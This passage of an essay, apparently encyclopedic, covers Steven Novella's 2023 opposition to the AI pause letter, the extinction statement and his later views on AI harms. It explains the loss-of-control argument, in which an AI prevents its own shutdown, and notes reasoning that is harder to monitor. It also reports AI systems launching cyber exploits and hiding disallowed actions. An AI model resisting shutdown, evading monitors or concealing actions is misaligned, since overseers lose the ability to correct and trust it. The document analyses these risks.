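# Steven Novella on AI existential risk and calls to pause AI development

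## Who Novella is and what the 2023 warnings said

Steven Novella is an American neurologist, blogger and podcaster who writes about science for the general public. In April 2023, prominent technologists were asking laboratories to pause work on more powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Novella opposed a pause and wanted more research instead, calling the alarm "misguided and verging on panic". He found some of the worries reasonable, including misinformation, but described the fear of losing control of AI as vague.

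Those remarks come from *AI – Is It Time to Panic?* (2023), a post on NeuroLogica Blog. The debate around the post was largely about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Novella wrote about calls to "pause or shutdown" AI, about control and about conscious machines, but he didn't use the words "existential" or "extinction", so any account of his 2023 view on extinction itself is partly inference.

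Novella works at the Yale School of Medicine, where his practice focuses on neuromuscular disorders, according to his profile at The Great Courses Plus, *Steven Novella*. His public work is in scientific skepticism, the practice of checking popular claims against evidence. He is president and co-founder of the New England Skeptical Society, and he hosts and produces a weekly science podcast, The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe, according to NeuroLogica Blog's *About The Author* page. Science-Based Medicine's *Steven P. Novella, MD* lists the blog's topics as neuroscience, general science, critical thinking and the media's handling of science.

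He comments on AI as a science communicator, not an AI researcher. His training is of some use when he compares machines with brains, but much less when he judges how fast AI will improve or whether engineers can control it, so his arguments on those questions can't rely on it. He also can't be speaking for skeptics as a group, because they disagree about AI. Skeptic magazine ran *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence* in the same issue as an article denying that AI is an existential threat.

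In September 2022, about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Novella and his brothers Bob and Jay published *The Skeptics' Guide to the Future*, a book on futurism. Publishers Weekly's 2022 review quotes their judgment that there "does not appear to be any reason" why human-level AI should be impossible. The quoted judgment doesn't cover when such AI might arrive or whether it would be dangerous, but it does rule out the reading that Novella later opposed the pause because he thought human-level AI was impossible.

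*The Skeptics' Guide to the Future* (Novella, 2022), the blog post announcing the book of the same name, listed AI among the emerging technologies most likely to have a profound impact. In it, Novella also described "futurism fallacies", common errors in picturing the future, such as extending a current trend indefinitely. He compared forecasting technology to forecasting weather and climate, because he thought the broad direction could reasonably be predicted even though the details are unpredictable beyond a short window. For example, he considered fusion power unlikely within 20 years, as likely as not within 50 and almost certain within 100. He gave no such odds for AI, but wrote that technological advance in general was accelerating.

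Large language models became widely known between the book and the blog post. A large language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. ChatGPT runs on one, and in March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger one, GPT-4. Novella classed these systems as narrow AI, which does particular tasks well without general understanding. General AI could handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. The organizers of the call for a pause thought the same products were already "becoming quite general", and much of the disagreement is about which description is right.

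### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme, large-scale risks from technology, called for the pause in an open letter (the "pause letter"). The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and reached the news a week later. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories at that point, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May there were 27,565. Some were leading AI scientists, such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Others, such as the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the politician Andrew Yang, had no more background in the field than Novella did.

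The central request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Only a handful of organizations could train such systems. Two days after the letter became news, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) made explicit that other AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on the market. Novella wrote that he did not think "we should pause AI development", but the signatories had asked for a much narrower pause.

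The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, but they named no inspector and no method of checking that laboratories had stopped. In the FAQ, the institute went a little further and suggested using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for how powerful the resulting system is, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold. It did not propose a figure, which is a gap because a laboratory cannot comply with a limit that nobody has set, and its rivals cannot check whether it has complied.

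During the six-month pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit and oversee. A system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Researchers were to stop building larger systems and work on making existing ones more accurate, more transparent and easier to interpret. The signatories also wanted AI developers to help policymakers develop regulation: authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The institute conceded in the FAQ that this list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The pause was supposed to start the process and gather political will for the rest.

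The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They did not specify which governments, or under what law. The Future of Life Institute answered the objection that other countries would use the time to catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It also thought the companies might welcome a pause, because each kept going partly for fear of the others, and a public commitment by all of them would remove that pressure. It cited as a precedent the scientists who halted experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and then agreed on rules for them at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

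Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that leaders at Google, OpenAI and OpenAI's partner Microsoft declined to sign the letter and rejected a voluntary pause. A few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did sign it.

The letter combines two kinds of reasons, which made it easy for critics to answer one and pass over the other. Its four questions are about propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and losing control of civilization. The first two concern near-term harms, meaning harms from existing or imminent AI, such as misinformation, manipulation and job loss. The last two concern existential risk. In the FAQ, the institute insisted that it cared about both and added more present harms, including discrimination and the concentration of economic power.

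The drafters also relied on the black box problem, the difficulty of finding out how a trained AI system reaches its outputs. A large language model's behavior emerges from training instead of being written line by line by engineers, and the drafters claimed that not even a system's creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control" it. They concluded that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, which puts the burden of proof on the developers. Novella identified this as the precautionary principle, the rule that a possibly grave harm justifies restraint before the harm is proved. He thought the principle was reasonable within limits but overstated in this case.

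### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a second, much shorter text, the extinction statement. Novella had published his post about a month earlier, so his accusation of panic cannot have been a reply to it.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is one sentence long. Its signatories hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and they rank the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They don't propose a pause, a deadline, a limit on training or a regulator. O'Brien reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the organizers kept the text to one sentence so that scientists who disagreed about the most likely dangers and the best remedies could all sign it.

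This helped attract prominent signatories. The New York Times' *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories, far fewer than the pause letter had gathered, but they included the heads of the leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, also signed. Bengio and Russell signed both texts. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the organizers noted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

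A person could agree that extinction from AI deserves serious attention and still think a six-month halt is a bad idea, so an argument against the pause letter is not necessarily an argument against the extinction statement. Altman, for example, had rejected the pause but signed the statement, and he favored an international regulator modeled on the UN's nuclear agency. Some critics concluded from the laboratory chiefs' signatures that dire warnings from the makers of AI advertise the power of their products and distract from regulation of present harms. Hendrycks answered that society could deal with both sets of problems at once.

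The signatories did not all think AI posed a risk of human extinction. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement, but two days after its release he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not believe AI posed such a risk. He had read the statement as a comparison that put AI "in the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a danger worth taking seriously "but not something to panic over". Spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him a very low bar. After seeing headlines about extinction, the focus of every one he cited, he decided that he should have paid more attention to that word and that he should stop signing group statements.

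Schneier also endorsed a guess by the commentators Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a significant scientific advance. That was only a guess, and one signatory's regret doesn't show how common his view was. But his example does show that the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many experts expected a catastrophe, or how soon. He signed the warning, yet his position is close to Novella's, and both men use the word "panic".

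The 2023 warnings varied widely, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was at the opposite extreme from Schneier. In a Time article published on 29 March 2023 and quoted in the magazine Skeptic, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He considered this the obvious outcome, not a remote chance.

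### The argument from loss of control

The basic argument for existential risk starts with developers building a system that is far better than people at planning and getting things done, and giving it a goal. That goal will probably differ a little from what they really wanted, because people leave most of what they care about unstated, but the system will pursue it anyway. Scientific American's *Our Final Invention* offers a deliberately absurd example, in which someone asks a superintelligent AI to win at chess and it converts the galaxy into a computer for calculating moves. Long before that point, people would try to correct the machine or switch it off. The machine can't win if it is off, so preventing the switch-off helps it achieve this goal, as it would almost any other. If the system can foresee and block the attempt, the result is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer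 correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. They may not get a second try, so the harm could be permanent. The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or malicious. David Krueger, a Cambridge computer scientist who helped push for the extinction statement, told O'Brien that AI need not be self-aware, or even set its own goals, to threaten humanity.

The argument is conditional, and people can reject it at several points. They can doubt that anyone will build a system so capable, that one will come soon, or that trained systems pursue goals in this single-minded way. Or, like Schneier, they can expect new security risks to be visible long before the really dangerous machines arrive. The flaws of 2023's chatbots are weaker evidence against the argument than they seem, because it was never about those chatbots. When the statement came out, Hendrycks told O'Brien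 that the worry was about future systems, not the ChatGPT of that day.

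## Why he opposed a pause in April 2023

Novella argued against a pause in roughly a thousand words on NeuroLogica Blog, giving several of his arguments only a sentence or two. He didn't name the texts he was answering, calling them only "the open letters and articles". His phrase "pause or shutdown" fits both the pause letter and Yudkowsky's Time article, which demanded a complete shutdown. The Conversation's *I used to work at Google and now I'm an AI researcher* listed both among the calls of a single week. Novella may also have had a third text in mind, which could explain where his description doesn't match the pause letter. According to the MetaFilter discussion *The mind of neural networks*, the Association for Mathematical Consciousness Science published an open letter on 26 April, the day before his post. Its signatories wanted faster research into consciousness, not a pause.

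### A vague fear

Novella asked what "the real worry" was and concluded that it was "just a vague fear" of losing control of powerful tools, or of having lost it already. This is a fair description of the pause letter, which asks whether people should risk losing control of civilization but never explains how that would happen. But other writers had explained it with a specific argument, right or wrong, about a system that keeps people from switching it off.

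Novella had published a version of it himself seven weeks earlier. In a 10 March post on NeuroLogica Blog, *Is AI Sentient* (2023), he described how his view of the risk to humanity had changed. At first he worried about sentient machines with their own agenda, but then he decided that narrow AI could do everything people needed and could not rebel. By March he thought that narrow AI might cause a catastrophe without being sentient. He argued that a program given a goal and complete freedom in how to reach it will find new approaches, and that some of these may have terrible side effects, in proportion to the program's power. As an example, which he admitted was simplified, he said that social media companies had set their algorithms to maximize viewing, and the algorithms did so by feeding people increasingly radical content.

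In March, Novella judged "full civilization collapse" from narrow AI unlikely but "not impossible", and he thought some lesser harms had already begun. A lasting collapse would count as an existential catastrophe, so this is better evidence of his 2023 view of existential risk than anything in the April post. The two posts are compatible, since he could think a disaster was possible and still find the alarm excessive. But he didn't mention the March argument in April, and it is hard to see why he would call other people's fear vague when he had just spelled out the same fear himself.

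The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI that year, made the same complaint more carefully. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he wrote that the story from a GPT-5 training run to the death of everyone had "a few too many gaps" for him to fill. He could just as easily tell a story in which GPT-5 saved the world, and he didn't see why the disaster should be a thousand or a million times more likely. One reader replied that even a 50 percent chance of disaster would be enough to justify a shutdown. That is correct, but the gaps Aaronson described are also a reason to doubt that the chance is as high as 50 percent.

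### The precautionary principle

Novella accused the letter writers of overstating the precautionary principle, but he didn't say where he would draw the line. Aaronson raised this difficulty by asking the signatories whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press, radio or the internet. He also asked when anyone would know that it was safe to resume, since otherwise the principle would apply forever.

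Aaronson thought that Yudkowsky's side could answer both questions. They believe that AI differs from every earlier technology because it could one day be to humans what humans are to orangutans, and that it will be safe to continue once researchers can explain mathematically why their systems won't do anything bad. These answers are consistent, but nobody knows how to meet the condition for continuing, so in practice the pause would be close to a permanent ban.

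The pause letter called for confidence in a system's safety to "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects", so a weak system would need little justification and a very powerful one a lot. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The Future of Life Institute replied, "That point is now." OpenAI had therefore already accepted some precaution in principle, and the disagreement was largely about timing. To show that the signatories had overstated the precautionary principle, Novella needed reasons to think that the next generation of systems would be harmless enough. He argued that the existing systems were brittle and that progress was about to slow.

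### Harms that had already begun

Two of the worries he considered were about present harms. He wrote that "that ship has sailed" on workplace disruption, and that the marketplace would have to sort out the effects. He also wrote that "we are already there" on misinformation, although he thought worries about stronger algorithms and deepfakes were legitimate.

The signatories wanted to hold back GPT-4's successors while society adapted, and this could still be useful after a harm has begun, because the harm can get much worse. Novella's concession about deepfakes concerns this kind of growth. He would have had a better argument if he had objected that six months is a very short delay for problems that take years to handle.

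Leaving the matter to the market also has an obvious problem. Paul Dourish, who directs a center for responsible technology at the University of California, Irvine, told Shani Murray that market competition "actively incentivizes exactly the problems" in the letter. The Conversation gave an example from that March, when a senior Microsoft executive reportedly described "very, very high" pressure from the company's chief executive to release GPT-4 and later models quickly. Competition may well show which AI products people will pay for, but it gives a company much less reason to care about people who never bought the product, such as voters who see fabricated news.

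### Narrow, brittle and not conscious

Novella thought GPT systems alarmed people because they imitated human speech so well. He thought they could do this partly because human speech is less original than people like to believe. He said that anyone who chatted with one for long would notice "how generic and soulless the responses are", and that AI search engines made things up. He called the systems "dumb and brittle in all the ways that narrow AI is dumb".

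He was firmest about consciousness, writing that AI systems "are not on a path to become conscious". He said he had recently explained why, most likely in NeuroLogica Blog's *Is AI Sentient Revisited* (3 April 2023). That post answered Blake Lemoine, a former Google employee who believed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Novella argued that behavior alone can't show whether an AI is sentient. He infers that other people are sentient because their brains resemble his, but he can't infer the same about LaMDA, because its high-level functioning isn't similar. Google had designed LaMDA to imitate human language and trained it on an enormous amount of it, so imitation already explains what it does. He also expected real sentience to emerge in simpler forms first, whereas LaMDA went straight to sounding like a person. He still expected that people would eventually build sentient machines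 from silicon.

These arguments are reasonable, and his training as a neurologist helps him make them. But they don't establish whether AI is dangerous, because the argument from loss of control applies equally to a machine that feels nothing. Novella's own example of chess supports this. Some early AI experts thought a machine would need something like a human mind to beat a master, but programs without one went on to beat every human player. He concluded that intelligence without sentience can achieve far more than people had assumed, which is a reason to take unconscious machines more seriously. The neuroscientist Anil Seth described the underlying mistake in Nautilus' *Why Conscious AI Is a Bad, Bad Idea*, writing that people know they are both intelligent and conscious, "and so assume the two go together".

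Novella still held the same view of consciousness three years later. In NeuroLogica Blog's *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026), he disputed Dawkins's claim that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is probably conscious. He asked ChatGPT whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away, and it recommended walking. When he reworded the question, it recommended driving, because otherwise the car wouldn't get there. He took this as proof that the system doesn't think. He also expected such failures to become rare and perhaps impossible to find, and he compared the systems to a magician whose tricks improve until nobody can see through them, though they remain tricks. The analogy works for consciousness but not for danger, because a system that only imitates thinking could still do real harm.

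### The black box problem

Novella had described the black box problem accurately in March, but in April he wrote that it "seems like something that can easily be fixed" if developers included "internal reporting on method" in the program. The problem was a central concern for signatories such as Stuart Russell, who discussed it on the radio program Science Friday that month, because people will struggle to control what they can't understand.

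His fix would work for ordinary software, where a programmer writes the steps and can add code to record each one. In a large language model, the method is spread over billions of numbers adjusted during training, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a complete record of the arithmetic. Developers can ask the model to describe its method, but the same opaque process produces that description, which may not match what happened.

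Developers later built something like the reporting he had in mind. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers worry this written reasoning is becoming less useful because more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in the text. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

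Researchers can also look inside the model. For years Lindsey's team tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it moved toward work that can help with safety within about 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Lindsey's reasons for the change include the need to investigate misbehaving models now, so the change doesn't show that full understanding is impossible. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Novella was wrong that the fix was easy, since specialists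 with complete access to their own models still haven't solved the problem more than three and a half years after his post.

### Putting AI in charge, and his own proposals

Novella answered nearly every worry he listed, if only briefly. The exception is the concern that people will put AI in charge of important parts of society and that it will "fail in unpredictable and catastrophic ways". He stated it in one sentence and then moved on to discuss consciousness. Near the end of the post, he suggested that AI programs may need "quality assurance" before anyone gives them control over a system, and compared this to approving self-driving cars. So he presumably thought that the danger was real and that checking AI programs before giving them control was the right response.

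The brittleness he described is not reassuring here, because an unreliable system is the wrong thing to put in charge. Aaronson argued that if GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, a smarter GPT-5 should be safer, and the laboratories should hurry. That would be true if people kept giving AI the same tasks, but they are more likely to give a better system harder tasks with less supervision.

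Quality assurance works for a self-driving car because driving is one job and testers can say what good driving is. A language model is much harder to approve because the same model may draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions. Quality assurance also depends on somebody deciding to hand over control. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed "cyber exploits" at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions that their developers had disallowed. Nobody had put them in charge of the systems they attacked.

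His other proposals were reporting on method, a possible right for artists to keep their work out of training data, and regulation, about which he would "proceed very carefully". His proposals overlap a lot with those in the pause letter. The letter also proposed more transparent systems, and its audits and certification would do much the same job as his quality assurance. It proposed far more regulation than he did, including new authorities and liability for harm. It included nothing on artists' rights. Its watermarks would help people recognize synthetic images but would do little for artists whose work had gone into the training data.

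Novella and the signatories differed mainly on when the checks should happen. Novella would let laboratories train any system and test it before it got control of anything. The signatories wanted safety rules in place before anyone trained a system stronger than GPT-4. His approach is cheaper and doesn't require predicting what an unbuilt system will do, but theirs makes more sense to someone who thinks a system could do serious damage before anyone approves it for use.

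### Whether progress was about to slow

Novella argued that part of the panic came from a futurism fallacy, the tendency to overestimate short-term progress and underestimate long-term progress. AI had just had a breakthrough, so people assumed the same pace would continue, which "is rarely the case". He mentioned talk of diminishing returns from making GPT systems more powerful, and expected that improving them, fixing their flaws and finding applications would "now take time".

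Even if people generally make this error, that is weak evidence that they were making it about AI in 2023, since some technologies do keep advancing quickly after a breakthrough. He also didn't apply the second half of the fallacy, that people underestimate long-term progress. If they do, they will tend to underestimate the systems of later decades, which were the main worry of the people who warned of extinction.

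He gave no date and no measure for the slowdown, so any test of it is rough. One useful measure is the Remote Labor Index, for which researchers give AI agents real paid freelance projects and count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about 16 times as much. In the same results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

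The index didn't exist before October 2025, so it can't show whether progress slowed in 2023 or 2024. A score of 2.5% two and a half years after GPT-4 came out would have fit Novella's forecast of a slowdown quite well. The later increase also looks dramatic as a ratio because the starting score was close to zero, and the best system still fails on more than half of the projects. Even so, a jump from almost none of the work to two-fifths of it in about a year doesn't look like diminishing returns. Three and a half years is still the short term compared with the decades in his fusion forecast, and his forecast of a slowdown was wrong for that period.

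### Whether a pause would have helped

The failed forecast removes one of his reasons for opposing the pause. He had written that the necessary work would "happen naturally", because the laboratories would have to spend time fixing and refining what they had. That would have given the signatories the slowdown they wanted without anyone imposing it, but the laboratories didn't slow down for long.

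His other reason was that people find out what a technology is good for, and what is wrong with it, by using it. Manufacturers designed microwave ovens for cooking, he wrote, but the ovens turned out to be terrible at cooking and excellent at heating. He wanted "research and use to sort this out, not a pause". But the signatories would have let the public go on using GPT-4 and researchers go on studying it, so most of the research and use he wanted could have continued. One of Aaronson's colleagues, a longtime skeptic of AI doom, signed the letter for the sake of this research. Academics had written papers on the safety problems of ChatGPT, and a few months later OpenAI made the papers obsolete by releasing GPT-4. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into conferences, but the point is serious, because testing takes time and testers can't finish if the system keeps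 changing.

Novella would have a stronger case if he made two narrower objections. Some flaws appear only in stronger systems, so nobody can study them until someone builds those systems. A pause might also have been hard to limit. In a comment on Aaronson's post, the computer scientist Henry Kautz called it "wishful thinking" that a government moratorium would stay limited to six months or to language models. He predicted years without research funding in the United States and Europe while China continued.

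Rapid progress after 2023 doesn't show that the pause would have worked. It makes preparation more valuable but six months look short. If a pause had delayed every later system by half a year and changed nothing else, an AI system would have reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in May 2027 instead of November 2026. The benefit would have depended on what people did with the time, and the signatories had left the threshold and the inspections to be decided later. By Aaronson's account, Yudkowsky's side considered six months "very far from sufficient" but better than nothing. The laboratories refused to stop, so nobody knows whether they would have used the six months to write safety protocols or to prepare for the next training run.

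## The harms he put first

After April 2023 Novella kept writing about AI, mostly about what companies and ordinary users were doing with it. In *Using AI for Neuroforecasting*, published on NeuroLogica Blog on 20 June 2023, he wrote that people should continue to develop AI and use it responsibly, and that highly restrictive laws were "likely unnecessary and counterproductive". He accepted that AI could be dangerous in the wrong hands, but suspected that the greatest disruption to people's lives might come from marketing rather than cyberterrorists or "AI run amok".

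The post appeared three weeks after the extinction statement but doesn't mention it, so it shows his general view rather than a response to the statement. The only AI news item in the first episode of his podcast after the statement was about AI séances, according to the rundown in ASTROCOHORS CLUB's *Skeptics Guide #934* (2023).

He ranked these harms only by how much each might disrupt people's lives, and he gave no probability that AI would run amok. Someone could agree that marketing will change daily life more and still worry more about a small chance of extinction, because extinction would be much worse.

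### The hit-song study

Novella's example was a study of pop music. In *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* (2023), Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak tried to tell hits from flops by measuring listeners' bodily responses. This is a kind of neuroforecasting, which predicts what a whole population will like from the brain activity or bodily responses of a small group.

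The researchers played 24 recent songs to 33 people who were wearing heart sensors. A streaming service had picked the songs. Thirteen were hits with more than 700,000 streams each, and 11 were flops. Commercial software converted the heart data into a score for "immersion", which is meant to combine attention and emotional response. The researchers averaged the scores across listeners, which left them with 24 data points, one for each song.

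When listeners didn't already know the songs, their ratings didn't help distinguish hits from flops, averaging 4.49 out of 10 for the hits and 4.48 for the flops. Immersion differed a little more, at 4.17 for hits and 4.10 for flops. A simple linear model using average immersion and a measure of each song's least immersive moments correctly identified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops, compared with about half of each by chance.

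The researchers also wanted to try machine learning, but 24 songs are far too few to train on, so they generated 10,000 synthetic observations by sampling from the statistical pattern of the real ones. They trained a model on half of these, and it was right 97% of the time on the other half.

Novella noticed the synthetic data and called the study "just a proof of concept". He wanted the researchers to test whether the model could predict real-world hits, not just match existing ones. This was sensible advice, but "proof of concept" turned out to be too generous. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called the results "bogus" in AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* because of data leakage, an error that occurs when a model's test data overlaps with its training data or closely resembles it.

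Here the researchers generated the 10,000 observations before splitting them, so both halves came from the same 24 songs. Almost all of the model's success came from a method that classifies each observation by finding the most similar ones in the training data. The training data contained so many near-copies that this method was almost bound to succeed. Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the error and reran the test on the original data. They reported on a Princeton University web page that the accuracy was "little better than random". Merritt and colleagues had also reported that their model classified 23 of the 24 real songs correctly, but this test has the same flaw, because the training data came from those songs. They acknowledged that they had no outside songs to check the model on and might have overfitted the data.

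This kind of mistake is common. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers across 17 fields.

The linear model's 69% is more modest, but it also depends on whether immersion measures anything useful. Stefan Koelsch, a neuroscientist at the University of Bergen, said in Scientific American's *Can Your Body’s Response to Music Predict Hit Songs?* that the measure needs more validation. Paul Zak, the study's senior researcher, co-founded the company that sells the software.

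### From songs to marketing

After his caveat, Novella assumed the method worked and asked what companies would do with it. Zak had suggested that wearable sensors could one day narrow a listener's choices from hundreds of songs to two or three. Novella pictured people wearing barely noticeable electrodes on their temples while a phone recorded their reactions. He pointed out that the same equipment could reveal preferences about almost anything. Companies would need a fun application to get people to wear it, but he thought the real purpose would be to collect marketing data.

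He saw this as an extension of the data collection that websites and apps already do to target advertising. He admitted that targeting has some use but found it annoying and "more than a little creepy". Zak proposed that people would opt in, but the data scientist Hoda Khalil told Scientific American that many users accept terms and conditions without reading them.

Novella then turned to culture, saying that people share fewer experiences when a service chooses entertainment for each of them separately. He thought the same was already happening with information, because platforms show people what will keep them engaged, and different parts of society end up in "mutually incomprehensible media bubbles". He also worried that an algorithm that serves people's existing tastes would never give them the chance to come to love music they disliked at first. He feared that a culture could lose this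 so slowly, over generations, that hardly anyone would notice. He allowed that there might be a backlash, and gave the revival of vinyl records as an early sign.

The argument combines two technologies with different effects. The model in the study was supposed to predict which songs would be popular with everyone. A streaming service that relied on it would play the same few songs to all its listeners, which might make culture duller but would also make it more shared. Only Zak's idea of personal sensors leads to separate bubbles.

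The failure of the 97% result doesn't refute Novella's worry, since companies already target people using much cruder data. But it does weaken the frightening part, that a company could "predict our every move". He took that capability seriously, though nobody had demonstrated it, because the consequences would be serious if it arrived. People who worry about loss of control reason the same way, and two months earlier he had called their fear vague. He could answer that everyone can already see a milder form of the marketing problem, which does make his prediction safer.

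### Jobs

Elon Musk predicted in late 2023 that AI would make paid work redundant. Novella doubted it in a NeuroLogica Blog post that November, *Will AI Make Work Redundant?* He began with a simple case in which automation lets 10 workers produce what 100 did, so 90 lose their jobs. But higher productivity also lowers prices and raises the wages of workers whose skills complement the machines. People then spend more, which creates new jobs. Workers have feared permanent replacement since the 19th century, but it has never happened.

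He thought that owners and executives do very well out of automation, skilled workers do fairly well, and low-skilled workers stagnate or lose ground, and that enough of this inequality could destabilize a society. He also expected AI to reach jobs that earlier automation had spared, such as those of editors, graphic artists, coders and legal assistants, and he knew an editor whose employer had already switched to AI. Asked whether this time was different, he answered, "I don't think so (at least not completely)."

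The qualification matters because his main remedy was education and training. Workers can stay ahead of machines only if they learn new skills faster than the machines do, and he asked whether this would "ultimately be a losing game". If so, some people might live on a basic income. He expected AI to be able to do every job only once general AI was combined with robots as capable as people. He thought this was highly likely to happen eventually, though probably later than optimists predict. He also wrote that he didn't expect "any simplistic AI apocalypse", but he was discussing work, so the remark is poor evidence of his view on extinction.

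In April, Novella expected the market to sort out AI's effects on workplaces. By November he wanted support for displaced workers, much better retraining, and action to stop a few people from using automation to grab disproportionate wealth or power. But support for displaced workers would do little for graduates who can't find a first job because employers use AI instead.

### Companions designed to please

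Novella's professional knowledge is most useful on AI companions, chatbots that people use for company, counseling or romance. In NeuroLogica Blog's *AI Companions* (2024), he explained that the brain processes things that seem to act on their own differently from inanimate objects. It too readily treats things as acting on their own, which is why people attribute feelings to cartoons. People therefore respond socially to a chatbot that behaves like a person, even when they know it is a machine.

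He thought this could do some good, because chatbots are patient and always available, can provide basic counseling cheaply, and can make people less lonely. He saw little harm in using them to supplement human relationships. One danger was that people who find relationships difficult would use a chatbot instead of working on the difficulty.

He thought a bigger threat was that companies would optimize companions to appeal to people's desires, whether or not this was good for them. He compared such companions to cheesecake, and expected market forces to favor "junk food" companions over healthy ones. A companion that flatters its user and has no needs gives the user no practice in compromising or thinking about someone else. Some users might also want a companion to abuse. He wondered whether that would give dark impulses a safe outlet or encourage them, and said the preliminary evidence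 suggested it would encourage them.

He cited research for the benefits, but his argument about lost social skills is a prediction without a study to support it. The prediction is still plausible, because a company that charges for a companion earns more when users keep coming back. He offered no remedy, concluding only that the outcome would depend on how people develop and use the technology. If the market favors the harmful version, as he expected, somebody other than the companies will have to intervene.

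### Misinformation and rushed products

By July 2025 he was more willing to call for rules. In NeuroLogica Blog's *What To Do About AI Slop* (2025), he described speaking to high school students who wanted to know how to cope with deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation. He gave them scientific skepticism's usual advice to trace claims to their original source, use several sources, and look for evidence against what they would like to believe. He didn't offer them a reliable way to spot AI content, because signs such as six-fingered hands were disappearing. He concluded that a picture or video "is no longer evidence of anything" until someone verifies it independently. That doubt also makes it easier to dismiss genuine evidence.

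He thought individual caution couldn't be the whole answer, any more than locking doors is the whole answer to crime. He endorsed several policies from a published commentary:

- AI companies would have to add a watermark or other tag to everything their systems generate.
- Governments would ban some content, such as child pornography, and companies would block requests for it.
- People would have legal rights over the use of their own image.
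- Platforms would have to label or remove deepfakes.

He thought misinformation was harder to deal with than deepfakes, because somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation and the big platforms don't want the job. But he thought leaving it unchecked would be grim, because voters who can't find reliable information among the falsehoods can't make informed decisions. He considered it an open question whether a modern democracy could survive that.

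Watermarks would help with fakes made by ordinary users of commercial products. They would do much less about a determined propagandist, who can run a model that doesn't add them. People who get used to the labels might also trust unlabeled fakes more. Image rights and platform rules would cover unlabeled fakes too, because they apply no matter how somebody made the fake.

Three weeks earlier, in NeuroLogica Blog's *The Real Risk of AI* (2025), he had blamed laziness and haste. He said he had long worried "existentially for humanity" about people sitting back while machines took care of everything. This suggests he could imagine AI damaging humanity's prospects without any machine rebelling, though the harm he described is far from the extinction that others were warning about. He also complained that companies were introducing AI before testing it properly. Changing the account for his work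 phone should have taken 20 minutes but took 10 days, and insiders had told him that a hastily introduced AI system was probably responsible. "Essentially AI is now in charge, and it doesn't work well," he wrote.

One bad experience with a phone company is weak evidence about society. Novella's remedy was for companies to introduce AI slowly, after stress-testing it, and to have staff who could see what it was doing and override it. He wanted slower deployment, but he still wasn't asking laboratories to stop training stronger models.

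### Whether the two kinds of risk compete for attention

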